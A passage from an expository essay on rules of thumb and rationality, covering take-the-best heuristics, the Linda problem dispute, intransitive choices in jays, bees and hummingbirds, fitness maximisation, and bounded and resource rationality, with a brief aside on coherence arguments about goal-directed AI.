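In take-the-best, weaker cues can never combine to override a stronger one. This does no harm if each cue should get more weight than all the later ones combined. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for the three cues in the table, Essen beats Bremen by 4 to 3, and adding up the weights always gives the same answer as stopping at the first difference. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, Bremen wins by 4 to 3, but stopping at the first difference still picks Essen. Gigerenzer and colleagues found weights of the first kind in only four of the 20 datasets.

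Which rule does better also depends on the number of cues. Take-the-best usually beats tallying when there are too few cues to tell all the objects apart. Telling 83 cities apart by yes-or-no facts, for example, takes at least seven cues, since six allow only 64 combinations. Tallying improves with more cues, because some can offset the errors of others.

People seem to adjust to such differences. In an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, participants judged which of two companies deserved a loan, using six cues. Take-the-best determined the correct answer about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum of all the cues did for another. As participants received feedback, choices that fitted take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

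Take-the-best is also less frugal than it looks, because someone has to work out the cues' validities and rank the cues before using it. Minimalist skips this step, and it was only about one percentage point less accurate in the German cities contest.

Parpart and colleagues challenge the idea that ignoring information is ever an advantage in itself. They show that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of Bayesian inference, which combines evidence with an assumption made beforehand, called a prior. Their first model takes the direction of each cue as given. Its prior for each cue's weight is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, with a spread of η. If η is very large, the data determine the weights and the model behaves much like regression. As η approaches zero, the expected weight of every cue approaches about 0.8η, regardless of the data. Weighting cues equally amounts to counting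 them, so the model becomes tallying. Another of their models has a prior against any overlap between cues, and it becomes take-the-best when that prior is infinitely strong.

In all 20 of Czerlinski's datasets, and at every training sample size, a prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions. Such a prior discounts some information without discarding it. When the directions of the cues were known in advance, even the regression end of the scale did better than tallying. Regression's earlier losses therefore came partly from estimating the wrong direction for some cues from small samples.

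This is a strong argument that simple rules succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment. It does little to weaken the practical case for using them. The proof assumes unlimited computing power, and Parpart and colleagues leave open whether a brain could carry out the intermediate calculations. An agent that tried would also need to find a suitable strength for its prior.

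### The dispute of 1996

Gigerenzer had meanwhile been attacking the heuristics-and-biases programme, and in 1996 the two sides exchanged replies in *Psychological Review*. Much of the argument concerned Linda, a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants had to say whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be the more probable answer because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

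The two sides disagreed less about the data than their tone suggests. Both accepted that people make fewer such errors when the question is about numbers of people. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, describe a question about a health survey of 100 men. When asked for percentages, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of the 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this error. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, says that similar wording reduced the error in the Linda problem from about 85% to 20% or less.

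Kahneman and Tversky thought that counting helps because it makes people notice that one group contains the other. If so, it should help much less when nobody sees both questions. They told participants to imagine 1,000 women like Linda, then asked some how many of the women were bank tellers and others how many were feminist bank tellers. The median answer was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers, but over 50 for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer correctly replied that answers from different people cannot contradict each other, but the result is still good evidence that people estimate numbers by resemblance when nothing alerts them to the overlap.

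Gigerenzer complained that vague terms such as "representativeness" can explain any result afterwards. A researcher can cite representativeness if people neglect the proportion of engineers in a group, and anchoring if they rely on it too much. Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness can be measured. When one group ranked occupations by how well a person resembled the stereotype, and another ranked them by probability, the rankings were nearly identical. This tests whether people judge by resemblance, but it doesn't show when they will stop doing so. Take-the-best is easier to refute because it specifies every step.

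No experiment could settle the complaint about narrow norms, because it was a disagreement about standards. Gigerenzer argued that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events. He therefore denied that researchers could call an answer about Linda a fallacy merely because it broke a rule of probability. Kahneman and Tversky called this "normative agnosticism" and asked whether it isn't a mistake to give both an event and its opposite a 99% probability. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* offers a less extreme reading of his position, in which he accepts that there are standards for judging single cases but objects that the researchers assumed theirs dogmatically.

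Kahneman and Tversky's best argument used bets, so it didn't depend on what "probable" means. Most participants preferred to bet that Linda was a feminist bank teller rather than that she was a bank teller, although the second bet would win whenever the first did, and possibly in other cases too.

### Being consistent and being right

In the bets on Linda, the inconsistent answer is also the less successful one, but consistency and success don't always go together. Suppose someone knows only that city A has been an exposition site and B has not, that B has a football team and C does not, and that C is a state capital and A is not. An early version of take-the-best stops only when it finds a definite yes for one city and a definite no for the other. Someone using that version judges A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A.

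At least one of those judgements must be wrong, because populations can't form a cycle. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a rule that always picked the smaller city would be consistent and always wrong. A method that sometimes produces cycles may also be right about as often as one that never does. Minimalist can produce cycles because it looks up cues in random order, yet it was right 64.7% of the time in the contest with German cities, compared with 65.8% for take-the-best, which is always transitive when it doesn't have to guess.

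Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that accuracy, speed and psychological plausibility matter more than internal consistency. This is persuasive for questions of fact but harder to apply to preferences, because accuracy has to be measured against something. In the contests, the researchers chose that standard, which was the population of a city or the price of a house. Research on choice also needs a standard. Hogarth and Karelaia, for example, calculate how likely various heuristics are to identify the best of three or more options, which requires a definition of "best".

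### Whether a toolbox implies a common scale

A person might use one rule to judge the size of cities and another to judge house prices. They never need to decide how many inhabitants are worth a given amount of money, because the right answer to one question doesn't affect the other. Czerlinski and colleagues averaged accuracy over 20 datasets, but that average reflects their own decision to weight the datasets equally.

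Rules for choosing are different, because choices compete for the same money and time. A single rule can still imply a ranking. Suppose someone chooses flats using take-the-best, checking first whether a flat is near work, then whether it is quiet, then whether it has a balcony. If they know all three facts about every flat, their choices are transitive, but the choices don't show how much more they care about one feature than another.

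Sometimes there may be no such amount. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that people treat some things as having no price. Somebody in deep financial trouble may refuse to kill for any sum. If they would also refuse any added risk of killing, however small, their ranking is clear but violates the continuity axiom.

Suppose someone has £100 to spend on a week's food and a coat. Their rule for food is to buy brands they recognise if they can afford them, and their rule for coats is to buy the warmest one they can afford. Recognised brands cost £60 and unknown ones £30, while the coats cost £40 and £70. If they buy the food first, they get recognised brands and the £40 coat. If they buy the coat first, they get the £70 coat and unknown brands. Both combinations cost £100, so they could have afforded either one in either order.

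Each rule ranks the options in its own shop, but neither determines how much warmth is worth giving up for familiar food. The person's purchases therefore fit one ranking of the combinations on days when they buy food first, and another on days when they buy coats first. If they always bought food first, a single ranking that puts food before warmth would fit all their purchases. An observer might then conclude that they value food above warmth, when they might buy food first only because the food shop is nearer.

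A collection of rules, each good at its own task, need not share a common scale. The scale would have to come from whatever settles conflicts between the rules, or from whatever shaped them. If people learned all their rules from one kind of reward, such as money, that reward could serve as a common standard even though it appeared in none of the rules. Rieskamp and Otto's participants learned which rule to use because an experimenter told them which answers were correct, but a person choosing between a warmer coat and better food gets no such feedback.

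## Rules of thumb shaped by natural selection

Natural selection might supply the common scale that a collection of separate rules lacks. Many of the rules animals follow spread because animals that followed them left more surviving offspring than animals that didn't. Biologists call this success fitness, and an animal's rules for feeding, mating and nesting may seem to serve the single objective of maximising it. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) quotes an early version of this approach from 1966, in which the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Eric Pianka proposed to predict what a species eats by working out what it would eat if it acted "in the most economical fashion".

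### Why a rule spread and how it works

When a greylag goose sees an egg just outside her nest, she stretches her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and rolls it back in. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who studied this behaviour in the 1930s, found that if they took the egg away halfway through, the goose went on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it. Geese will also roll in golf balls, and model eggs too big for any goose to have laid. The rule is roughly to pull in smooth, rounded objects near the nest and to finish the movement once it has begun. It works well where such objects are nearly always eggs and nothing removes them partway through.

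The females of one Australian jewel beetle are large, brown and shiny, with dimpled wing cases. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were also brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the wing cases do. Trying to mate with large, brown, shiny, bumpy objects was a good rule for males until people began discarding such bottles.

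Some animals settle in the wrong places for a similar reason. Bobolinks, North American songbirds, nest on the ground in tall grass. On the prairie, grass that was tall in spring gave them cover for long enough to raise a brood. Hayfields also have tall grass in spring, but farmers often mow them before the young can fly. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt reflects such light too, so mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs dry out. Biologists call such places ecological traps.

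The beetle's rule spread because it led males to females and so to offspring, but the bottle's colour, shine and texture are enough to explain why a male tries to mate with it. In the early 1990s, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms in general as executing adaptations instead of maximising fitness. A beetle that maximised fitness would need some way to detect that mating with a bottle produces no young. A male beetle never meets his young, so, like the blue-shooting robot, he has nothing that could correct the error.

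Past success also does not show which rule an animal follows. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), point out that several rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved but very differently in a new one, such as a laboratory. Before there were brown bottles, the rules "mate with females" and "mate with shiny brown things" led to nearly the same matings. Selection could favour one over the other only through side effects, such as how much brain tissue each required.

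### Jays, bees, hummingbirds and slime moulds

None of these mistakes shows that an animal lacks a consistent ranking, since a beetle that always preferred bottles to females would have one. To test consistency, researchers have to give animals repeated choices among the same options.

In 1997, an experimenter in Ontario let twelve wild grey jays that were storing food for winter take raisins from either of two wire-mesh tubes. Each tube held one raisin 28 cm from the entrance, two at 42 cm or three at 56 cm. Going deeper presumably feels more dangerous to a jay. Each bird chose 50 times between each pair of options. On average, the jays chose one raisin over two 71% of the time and two over three 82% of the time, but one over three only 48% of the time.

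Five of the twelve jays had a full cycle, because they also chose three raisins over one more often than not. In most of these birds, the preference for three over one was too weak to rule out chance. The clearest case is a jay that took two raisins over three every time and one over two 78% of the time. Under any mixture of consistent rankings, this bird should have taken one raisin over three at least 78% of the time, but it did so only 48% of the time. A jay would behave roughly this way if it took the nearer food unless the other tube held much more, which is the rule Tversky's employer used for job applicants.

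*Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (Shafir, 1994) reports a similar test of 15 bees, using artificial flowers that varied in depth and amount of sugar water. Three of the bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A.

Other experiments add a decoy. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) offered 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in the Rocky Mountains two kinds of artificial flower, one with more nectar and one with sweeter nectar. Each bird made at least 150 choices between these two, and at least 150 more with a decoy also present. The decoy had less nectar than the sweeter flower, and its nectar was less sweet. Between the two tests, the researchers changed the colours that marked the flowers so that the birds had to learn them afresh. They analysed the last 100 choices in each test.

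| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Net energy | Visits without decoy | Visits with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 45 µl | 30% | 92.0 J/s | 59% | 54% |
| Sweet | 15 µl | 40% | 81.9 J/s | 41% | 28% |
| Decoy | 10 µl | 35% | 59.5 J/s | | 17% |

In people, a decoy like this tends to help the option that beats it on every count, so Bateson and colleagues expected the sweet flower to gain. Instead, the large flower's share of visits to the two original flowers rose from 59% to 66% (p = 0.039).

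These averages could still come from consistent rankings if each bird switched among several, and the rankings with the decoy at the top usually had the sweet flower second. But seven birds made more visits in total to one of the original flowers when the decoy was there, which no mixture of rankings allows. With only 100 visits per test, some of those increases could be due to chance. Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have paid attention mainly to volume, so the decoy competed with the sweet flower because their volumes were similar. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the seven birds' extra visits.

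The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no brain and spends much of its life as one large cell that creeps towards food. According to the review *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), it consistently picks the better of two foods that differ in a single respect, such as calories. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes an experiment by Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) in which starved slime moulds could move towards a better food or a worse one. When the researchers added a third food that was worse still, the moulds chose the best one much more often than when they had only two options. Evidently, even an organism without a brain can compare options with one another instead of giving each a fixed value.

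Many animals have passed tests of whether their preferences are transitive. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked females from different inbred lines in a single transitive order and had more offspring as a result. A 2025 review, *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce.

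A species can choose consistently in one task and inconsistently in another, so a single task is not enough to classify it. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports a full cycle in a nematode worm's preferences among three odours, and traces it to the way one odour changes the response to another inside single sensory neurons. But *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) reports that the same species chooses foods as if it were maximising a utility function.

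### Whether the birds were equally hungry

Someone may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call this a cycle, because the person's appetite has changed. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) uses this example to raise a problem with animal experiments. A researcher can tell a person what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them repeatedly. If the options are food, animals that train on different sets of options may eat different amounts.

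They tested this idea with starlings. One option gave a larger meal after a longer wait, and the other gave a smaller meal sooner. Both provided half a unit of food per second of waiting. The two decoys provided only a quarter of a unit per second, but one gave larger portions. A minute passed between feeding opportunities whatever the bird chose, so birds trained with the large-portion decoy ate more overall.

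In one experiment, the researchers left out the decoys and gave the starlings extra food to mimic the difference in intake. The birds preferred the larger, later meal more strongly when they had eaten less (p < 0.01). Another experiment used the decoys with two groups of six birds. In the group that ate only what it earned, preferences shifted in the same direction, and some comparisons appeared to violate menu consistency. In the other group, extra food made up the difference between the decoys, and the researchers detected no shift. In both groups, having the decoy on offer at the moment of choice did not affect the birds' preferences, as long as they had trained on the same options.

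A failure to find an effect in groups of six birds is weak evidence that there is none. But the experiment without decoys shows that a difference in feeding can produce the shift by itself, and that result is much stronger evidence.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply the same explanation to the hummingbirds. Visits to the decoy brought in less energy, so the birds may have been hungrier when it was present and turned to the flower with the highest net energy. This explanation correctly predicts the direction of the change, which Bateson's team had got wrong. But it works only if the hummingbirds didn't make up for the poorer flowers by feeding more often or visiting more flowers each time, as they were free to do.

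Schuck-Paim and colleagues also reinterpret a different experiment with grey jays. Some birds spent their first 25 visits choosing between one raisin and three, and others between one raisin and one. The second group was later more willing to go deep into a tube for three raisins. By then, the first group had collected about 62 raisins and the second only 25, so hunger may have given the second group more reason to take the risk. The researchers don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency. It is a less obvious explanation for the jays whose preferences ran in a circle, because each bird took all three tests and the experimenter balanced the order across birds.

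When hunger explains the animal's choices, they can fit a single ranking of meals at each level of its energy reserves, much like the choices of Simon's foraging organism.

### A cycle that brings in the most food

An animal may also have good reason to make cyclic choices when its hunger doesn't change. The biologist Alasdair Houston argued in 1997 that the value of taking one food depends on what the animal can do afterwards, which depends on the other foods around. In 2014, John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston published a model that extends this argument. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* gives the model's two premises: the foods on offer now indicate which ones are likely to be on offer soon, and the foods take different amounts of time to eat.

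Huneman and Martens work through a simplified case with three foods. The time units are arbitrary, so call them minutes.

| Food | Energy | Time to eat | Energy per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 minutes | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 minutes | 1.6 |
| C | 18 | 10 minutes | 1.8 |

A and C disappear after the first minute unless the animal has already started eating them. If B is there at the start, it remains available throughout. Any food that is absent at the start stays absent. Selection favours animals that gain the most energy over the next 20 minutes.

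- Offered A and B, the animal should choose B. Eating B four times gives 32 units of energy, while A gives 20.
- Offered B and C, it should choose C. Eating C and then B twice gives 18 + 16 = 34 units, while eating B four times gives 32.
- Offered A and C, it should choose A. C gives only 18 units, and afterwards there is nothing left to eat, while A gives 20.

The best choices therefore form a cycle, with B chosen over A, C over B, and A over C. If all three foods are on offer, the animal should eat C and then B twice, for 34 units. Adding B to a choice between A and C changes the best first choice from A to C, which violates menu consistency.

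A finer description removes both problems. Over 20 minutes, the animal is choosing among four courses of action: C followed by two helpings of B (34 units), four helpings of B (32), A alone (20), and C alone (18). It takes the available course that yields the most units, so it has one ranking and, in effect, one objective. Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014) quotes the economist Herbert Gintis making much the same objection, that the choices only seem to break the rules, because there are more than three options.

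A biologist can measure energy, eating times and the chance that a food will disappear without looking at the animal's choices, so this redescription is less arbitrary than an unrestricted one, which can make any behaviour look consistent. If this redescription is right, adding B should no longer change an animal's choice between A and C once the animal learns that B's presence doesn't affect what it can eat later. Latty told Nature News that researchers might be able to test the idea by training animals on foods with different chances of disappearing and reappearing.

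If the switch persisted however long the training lasted, the animal would be following an inherited rule that uses the options available today to predict future ones, even where they are no guide. A ranking by energy would fit its choices in the environment where the rule evolved, but not in the laboratory. The model shows that selection can produce cyclic choices, but nobody has shown that this is why the jays' or the bees' choices were cyclic.

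### Whether fitness is the real objective

If fitness were the objective behind all these rules, something would have to have that objective. Huneman and Martens distinguish two candidates. The first is natural selection itself, which some biologists treat as the agent that maximises. The objective would then belong to selection, not to the goose or the beetle, but selection doesn't consider options or plan ahead. It also doesn't always produce the fittest possible population. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene is better protected against malaria, while a person with two copies has a serious disease. Where malaria is common, one copy is best, but selection can't give everybody that combination, because when both parents have one copy, on average only half their children will.

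The other candidate is the individual animal, which might behave as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that the idea that selection maximises fitness has a poor reputation in population genetics, while the idea that organisms behave as if trying to maximise their fitness remains widespread elsewhere in biology. He distinguishes four claims that people make about fitness maximisation.

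It is also hard to say what the individual would be maximising. Worker honeybees normally leave no offspring, so biologists must count the young that they help their relatives to raise. Risk adds a complication, which Huneman and Martens illustrate with an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha. In a version with offspring, one type of animal always has 5 young, and another has either 9 or 1 with equal probability. Both average 5. If each animal's luck is independent, neither type has a long-run advantage in a large population. But if the weather gives all the risky animals the same luck, a good year and a bad year together multiply the safe type by 5 × 5 = 25 and the risky type by only 9 × 1 = 9. The safe type takes over, although individuals of both types have the same expected number of young.

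When all the luck is shared, the usual expected-utility formula holds again if the animal's utility is the logarithm of its number of offspring. This no longer works when some luck is shared and some is individual, because selection then also depends on how one animal's luck is related to another's, which an ordinary utility function for the animal's own outcomes leaves out.

A more practical test of fitness as an objective is whether it predicts behaviour. It does fairly well in familiar surroundings. The hummingbirds ranked the three flowers by net energy with or without the decoy, and the male fruit flies chose females who gave them more offspring. In new surroundings it often fails, wrongly predicting that beetles will leave bottles alone and that bobolinks will avoid hayfields. Someone who knew the beetle's rule could have predicted the trouble with bottles.

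Knowing what a rule was good for can still help researchers work out what the rule is. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015) examines why starlings prefer an option that gives less food but immediately signals whether food is coming. The birds had learned the odds. When choosing directly between signals, they picked the one for food over one for a 50% chance of food in more than 80% of trials, and hardly ever picked the one for no food. The proposed explanation is that early news is useful in the wild, where a starling that learns no food is coming can look elsewhere. In the experiment, the birds had to wait anyway, but they still chose the informative option.

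Huneman and Martens warn that one can always call an odd choice a by-product of doing well in some other environment, but that this explains very little without a quantitative model or independent evidence. One of their own examples seems open to this objection. They suggest that a third option might confuse hummingbirds because the species evolved making choices between two, but Bateson and colleagues point out that wild animals often face more than two options at once.

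### Sweetness and status

People presumably like sweet food because, for most of human history, sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit and therefore of energy. Artificial sweeteners have the taste without the energy. Many people buy diet drinks because they have no calories, so they are not making a mistake like the beetle's with the bottle. Learning why their ancestors came to like sugar gives them no reason to want the sugar back. Contraception is an even clearer case, since people use it to avoid the offspring that sexual desire evolved to produce.

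A common hypothesis is that people care about status because rank affected access to food and mates in ancestral groups. Some people now work hard for a high position in an online game, which brings them neither. One player might want the respect of the other players, another might want what respect usually brings, and a third might want to see the number go up. These wants would have led to much the same behaviour in a small group where everyone knew each other. We cannot work out from this hypothesis which of them a particular player has, because it would apply equally to all three.

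A shared origin doesn't give these wants a common scale either. Selection may have kept the desires for food and status roughly in proportion to their effects on reproduction in earlier environments. With cheap sugar and millions of potential rivals online, the proportions no longer match those effects, and few people would adjust their lives to restore the match. People who decide that they eat too many sweets or care too much about status usually cite their health, their friends or their peace of mind, which are other things they want, and seldom the number of their descendants.

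## Whether every rule can be redescribed as maximising something

Biologists often describe a beetle as behaving as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, although nothing in the beetle represents offspring. Economists describe shoppers and firms similarly. If fitting such a description is enough to have an objective, then any agent that follows a rule may have one, because an observer can always find something that the rule maximises. It is much harder to find an objective that explains more than a list of the agent's actions would.

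### Leaves, billiard players and firms

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman compared firms to leaves on a tree and to an expert billiard player. Leaves grow more densely on the sunny side, as if each leaf knew the physics of light and moved to wherever it would get the most sun. The billiard player shoots as if working out the path of each ball from complicated formulas. These assumptions give good predictions, even though nobody believes that leaves or billiard players do the calculations. Friedman thought that economists should also judge the claim that firms maximise their expected returns by its predictions. He considered asking business people how they set prices about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they had lived so long.

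Friedman also expected the predictions to be good because firms that stray too far from maximising their returns tend to lose money and disappear. The survivors will therefore look like maximisers even if they rely on habit or luck.

Simon rejected this argument, which he called the "principle of unreality" in *Testability and Approximation*, written for a 1962 symposium on Friedman's method. He set out his objections more fully in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). Friedman had pointed out that the formula for a body falling in a vacuum works for a ball dropped from a roof, despite the air. Simon replied that it works because the air hardly slows the ball, so the assumption of a vacuum is nearly true. The formula predicts a feather's fall badly because that assumption is then badly wrong.

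Simon also pointed out that researchers can find out whether people maximise by watching them make decisions, second by second if necessary, without waiting for market data. He argued that the market data don't favour maximising anyway. The best-known success of the maximising assumption is the prediction that people buy less of something when its price rises, but Gary Becker had shown in 1962 that many other decision rules have the same effect. Suppose shoppers with no preferences each divide £12 at random between apples and other things, spending an average of £6 on apples. They buy an average of six apples when apples are £1 each, but only three when they are £2.

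Simon argued that maximising is short to state but assumes far more about people's mental powers than satisficing does. He was answering a defence that Friedman's supporters might make, that maximising is still the simplest theory that works. He joked that economists who defend it this way "believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice", meaning that they settle for a good-enough theory themselves.

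Deichsel and Pyka (2009), in *A Pragmatic Reading of Friedman's Methodological Essay*, argue that critics wrongly accuse Friedman of treating assumptions as irrelevant. He accepted that they can help to specify when a theory applies. On this reading, his method is reasonable for predicting the price of apples, but such predictions are poor evidence about what any particular shopper wants. His argument from survival doesn't provide that evidence either, since shoppers who choose badly are seldom forced out of the market.

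### A utility function for any behaviour

There is a way to find a utility function for any agent without knowing anything about markets or natural selection. Take the agent's policy, and call a complete record of what the agent observes and does a history. Then define

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy produces only histories worth 1, whatever happens around it, so its expected utility is 1, the maximum. An agent that departs from the policy in some situation that might arise has an expected utility below 1. The policy is therefore optimal, even if it looks foolish. For an agent that acts at random, the argument needs one more step, such as counting the agent's random numbers among its observations.

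The construction cannot be used to predict what an agent will do, because writing down the function requires knowing the policy first. Suppose an observer has seen a robot act ten times and wants to know whether it will fire its laser next. One function assigns 1 to the history in which the robot makes those ten moves and then fires, and another assigns 1 to the history in which it makes the same ten moves and then rolls on. Both functions fit the ten observed moves, but they give different predictions for the eleventh.

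The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in 2018 to criticise an argument about advanced AI. The argument holds that a highly intelligent system would avoid inconsistent choices, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals in a way that could be dangerous. Shah replied that a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility, for a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches. Nobody would call this robot goal-directed. One version of the counterargument, given in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, is that not all behaviour is dangerous, so a notion of goal-directedness that is consistent with any behaviour can't imply danger.

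Shah still thought people were quite likely to build AI systems that have goals. He thought the reasons were what people want from such systems and how they build them, which the theorems leave out.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objects that the triviality point misunderstands what such theorems are about. They concern whether a system maximises utility over some specified set of things. The paper's own theorem allows only utility over final states, which rules out a good deal. For example, someone who pays to ride a circular tram route and gets off where they got on ends up in the same state, minus the fare. They have wasted their money if only final states count, but not necessarily if utility can depend on histories, because they may have enjoyed the ride.

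The reply is correct about the theorem, but restricting the function to final states needs its own justification for each agent. People often care about how an outcome came about, such as whether they won a game fairly, and a function over final states leaves this out. A function over complete histories can include it, but can also fit any other behaviour.

### How finely to describe the options

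The same trick works on a smaller scale. The voter who always picks the middle candidate chose candidate 3 out of five, then candidate 4 after 1 and 2 dropped out. An observer can remove the conflict by treating "candidate 3 with five running" and "candidate 3 with three running" as different options. If every option's description includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus, so no two choices can conflict.

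The philosopher John Broome discussed this problem in 1991 with the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice says there is no cycle. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly, while staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. This splits one option into two, and he ranks the resulting four as follows:

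1. Home, when the alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the alternative is mountaineering

Broome worried that if Maurice may always split options like this, transitivity rules nothing out. So he proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A variant lets Maurice split options as he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between the two versions unless they differ in such a way. Under either rule, the diner who switched to steak can still count as consistent, because it is rational to prefer a steak from a better kitchen. People who switched to camera B when the useless camera C appeared cannot, unless they learned something about B from C, because B takes the same photographs whether or not C is available.

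To apply Broome's rules, somebody has to decide which preferences are rational. Philosophers influenced by David Hume hold that only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Broome argued that these philosophers therefore can't accept his rules, and so can't use transitivity to criticise any pattern of actual choices.

James Dreier suggested in 1996 that Maurice's own attitudes could settle the matter. Maurice may count the two ways of staying at home as separate options if he cares about the difference between them, but not if he simply hadn't noticed the cycle. One can ask Maurice whether he would prefer staying at home, with Rome as the alternative, to mountaineering, but nobody can offer him that choice, because mountaineering would then be the alternative to staying at home.

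This is more permissive than Broome's proposal and seems closer to how people ordinarily judge each other's choices. It also means behaviour alone can't show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent. The observer needs other evidence to support their description of the options, such as what the agent notices, remembers or says it cares about.

### The best program for a limited machine

A less trivial way to give a rule-follower an objective is to start with a utility function and ask which rule would serve it best, given the agent's limits. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian did this in 1995 with a standard they called bounded optimality. It applies to the program a machine runs, not to each of its actions. The best program is

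p* = argmax V(p, M, E, U), over all programs p that machine M can run.

Here V is the average utility, measured by U, that the machine achieves when it runs program p in environment E, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest V.

They illustrated the idea with an automated mail sorter. Suppose the machine can read a postcode in one second with 80% accuracy or in three seconds with 95% accuracy. If a letter arrives every four seconds, the slow method is better. If a letter arrives every two seconds, the slow method can handle only two letters in three and sorts about 63% of all the post correctly, so the fast method is better. The better method changes with the arrival rate, although the machine and the designer's objective stay the same.

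Finding the best program is often too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on all large enough problems as the best program does on the original machine.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply a similar idea to people under the name resource rationality. In simplified form, their 2020 definition of the best strategy is

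h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(h)] }, over all strategies h that the person's brain can carry out.

The cost is the time and mental effort that the strategy uses. The shopper who weighs the cost of another price quote makes a similar calculation, but leaves out the effort of thinking.

Suppose someone must choose between two options and wins a prize if they pick the better one. They can imagine how each would turn out, and each of these mental samples favours the better option 70% of the time but costs 0.05 of the prize. If they take one sample and follow it, they can expect 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 of the prize. If they take three and follow the majority, they are right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, but the samples cost 0.15, which leaves about 0.63. Taking one sample is therefore better than taking three, even though it raises the chance of being wrong from 22% to 30%.

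This person always wants the prize and thinks about it for a sensible amount of time, but an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that their preferences were very noisy.

The answer also depends on which strategies the person can use. If they can take two samples and add a third only when the first two disagree, they are still right 78.4% of the time but take only 2.42 samples on average. Their expected payoff is about 0.66, slightly more than with one sample. If remembering the earlier samples lowers the payoff by another 0.02, one sample is best again.

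### Anchoring as a way to save time

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues have used this approach to explain anchoring. They assume that people adjust the starting number in steps. Each step removes a share of the remaining error, so later steps achieve less but take just as long. At some point another step is no longer worth the time, and the person stops with an answer still too close to the anchor.

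Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment can illustrate this. The median answers were 25% after a spin of 10 and 45% after a spin of 65. Suppose both groups were adjusting towards 34%, and each step removed 40% of the remaining distance. Two steps would take the first group from 10 to about 25 and the second from 65 to about 45. A third step would bring them only three to five percentage points closer. Stopping after two steps is then optimal if taking another step is as undesirable as five percentage points of error.

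This fit is weak evidence, because the 34%, the 40% and the penalty for each step were all chosen to match the answers. In two more informative experiments, published in 2018, Lieder and colleagues controlled what participants knew and separately varied the penalties for taking time and for being wrong. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher, whether they came up with the starting number themselves or the experimenters supplied it.

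A person who made a fixed number of adjustments would not respond like this. But anyone who cares at all about both time and accuracy should respond in this direction, so the result shows that people take both into account. It is much weaker evidence that they strike the best possible balance between the two.

### Who chooses the utility function and the costs

The oldest objection is that deciding how much to think also takes thought. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed this problem in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered a person who must bet on a distant digit of π. Standard theory requires the person to calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for that cost. He suspected this would lead to paradox, but couldn't prove it.

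Taking one mental sample is better than taking three by only 0.016 of the prize. Working this out for a single choice isn't worthwhile if it takes even as much effort as one more sample, which is equivalent to 0.05 of the prize. A regress arises because the person would have to decide whether to work it out, and then whether that decision was worth making.

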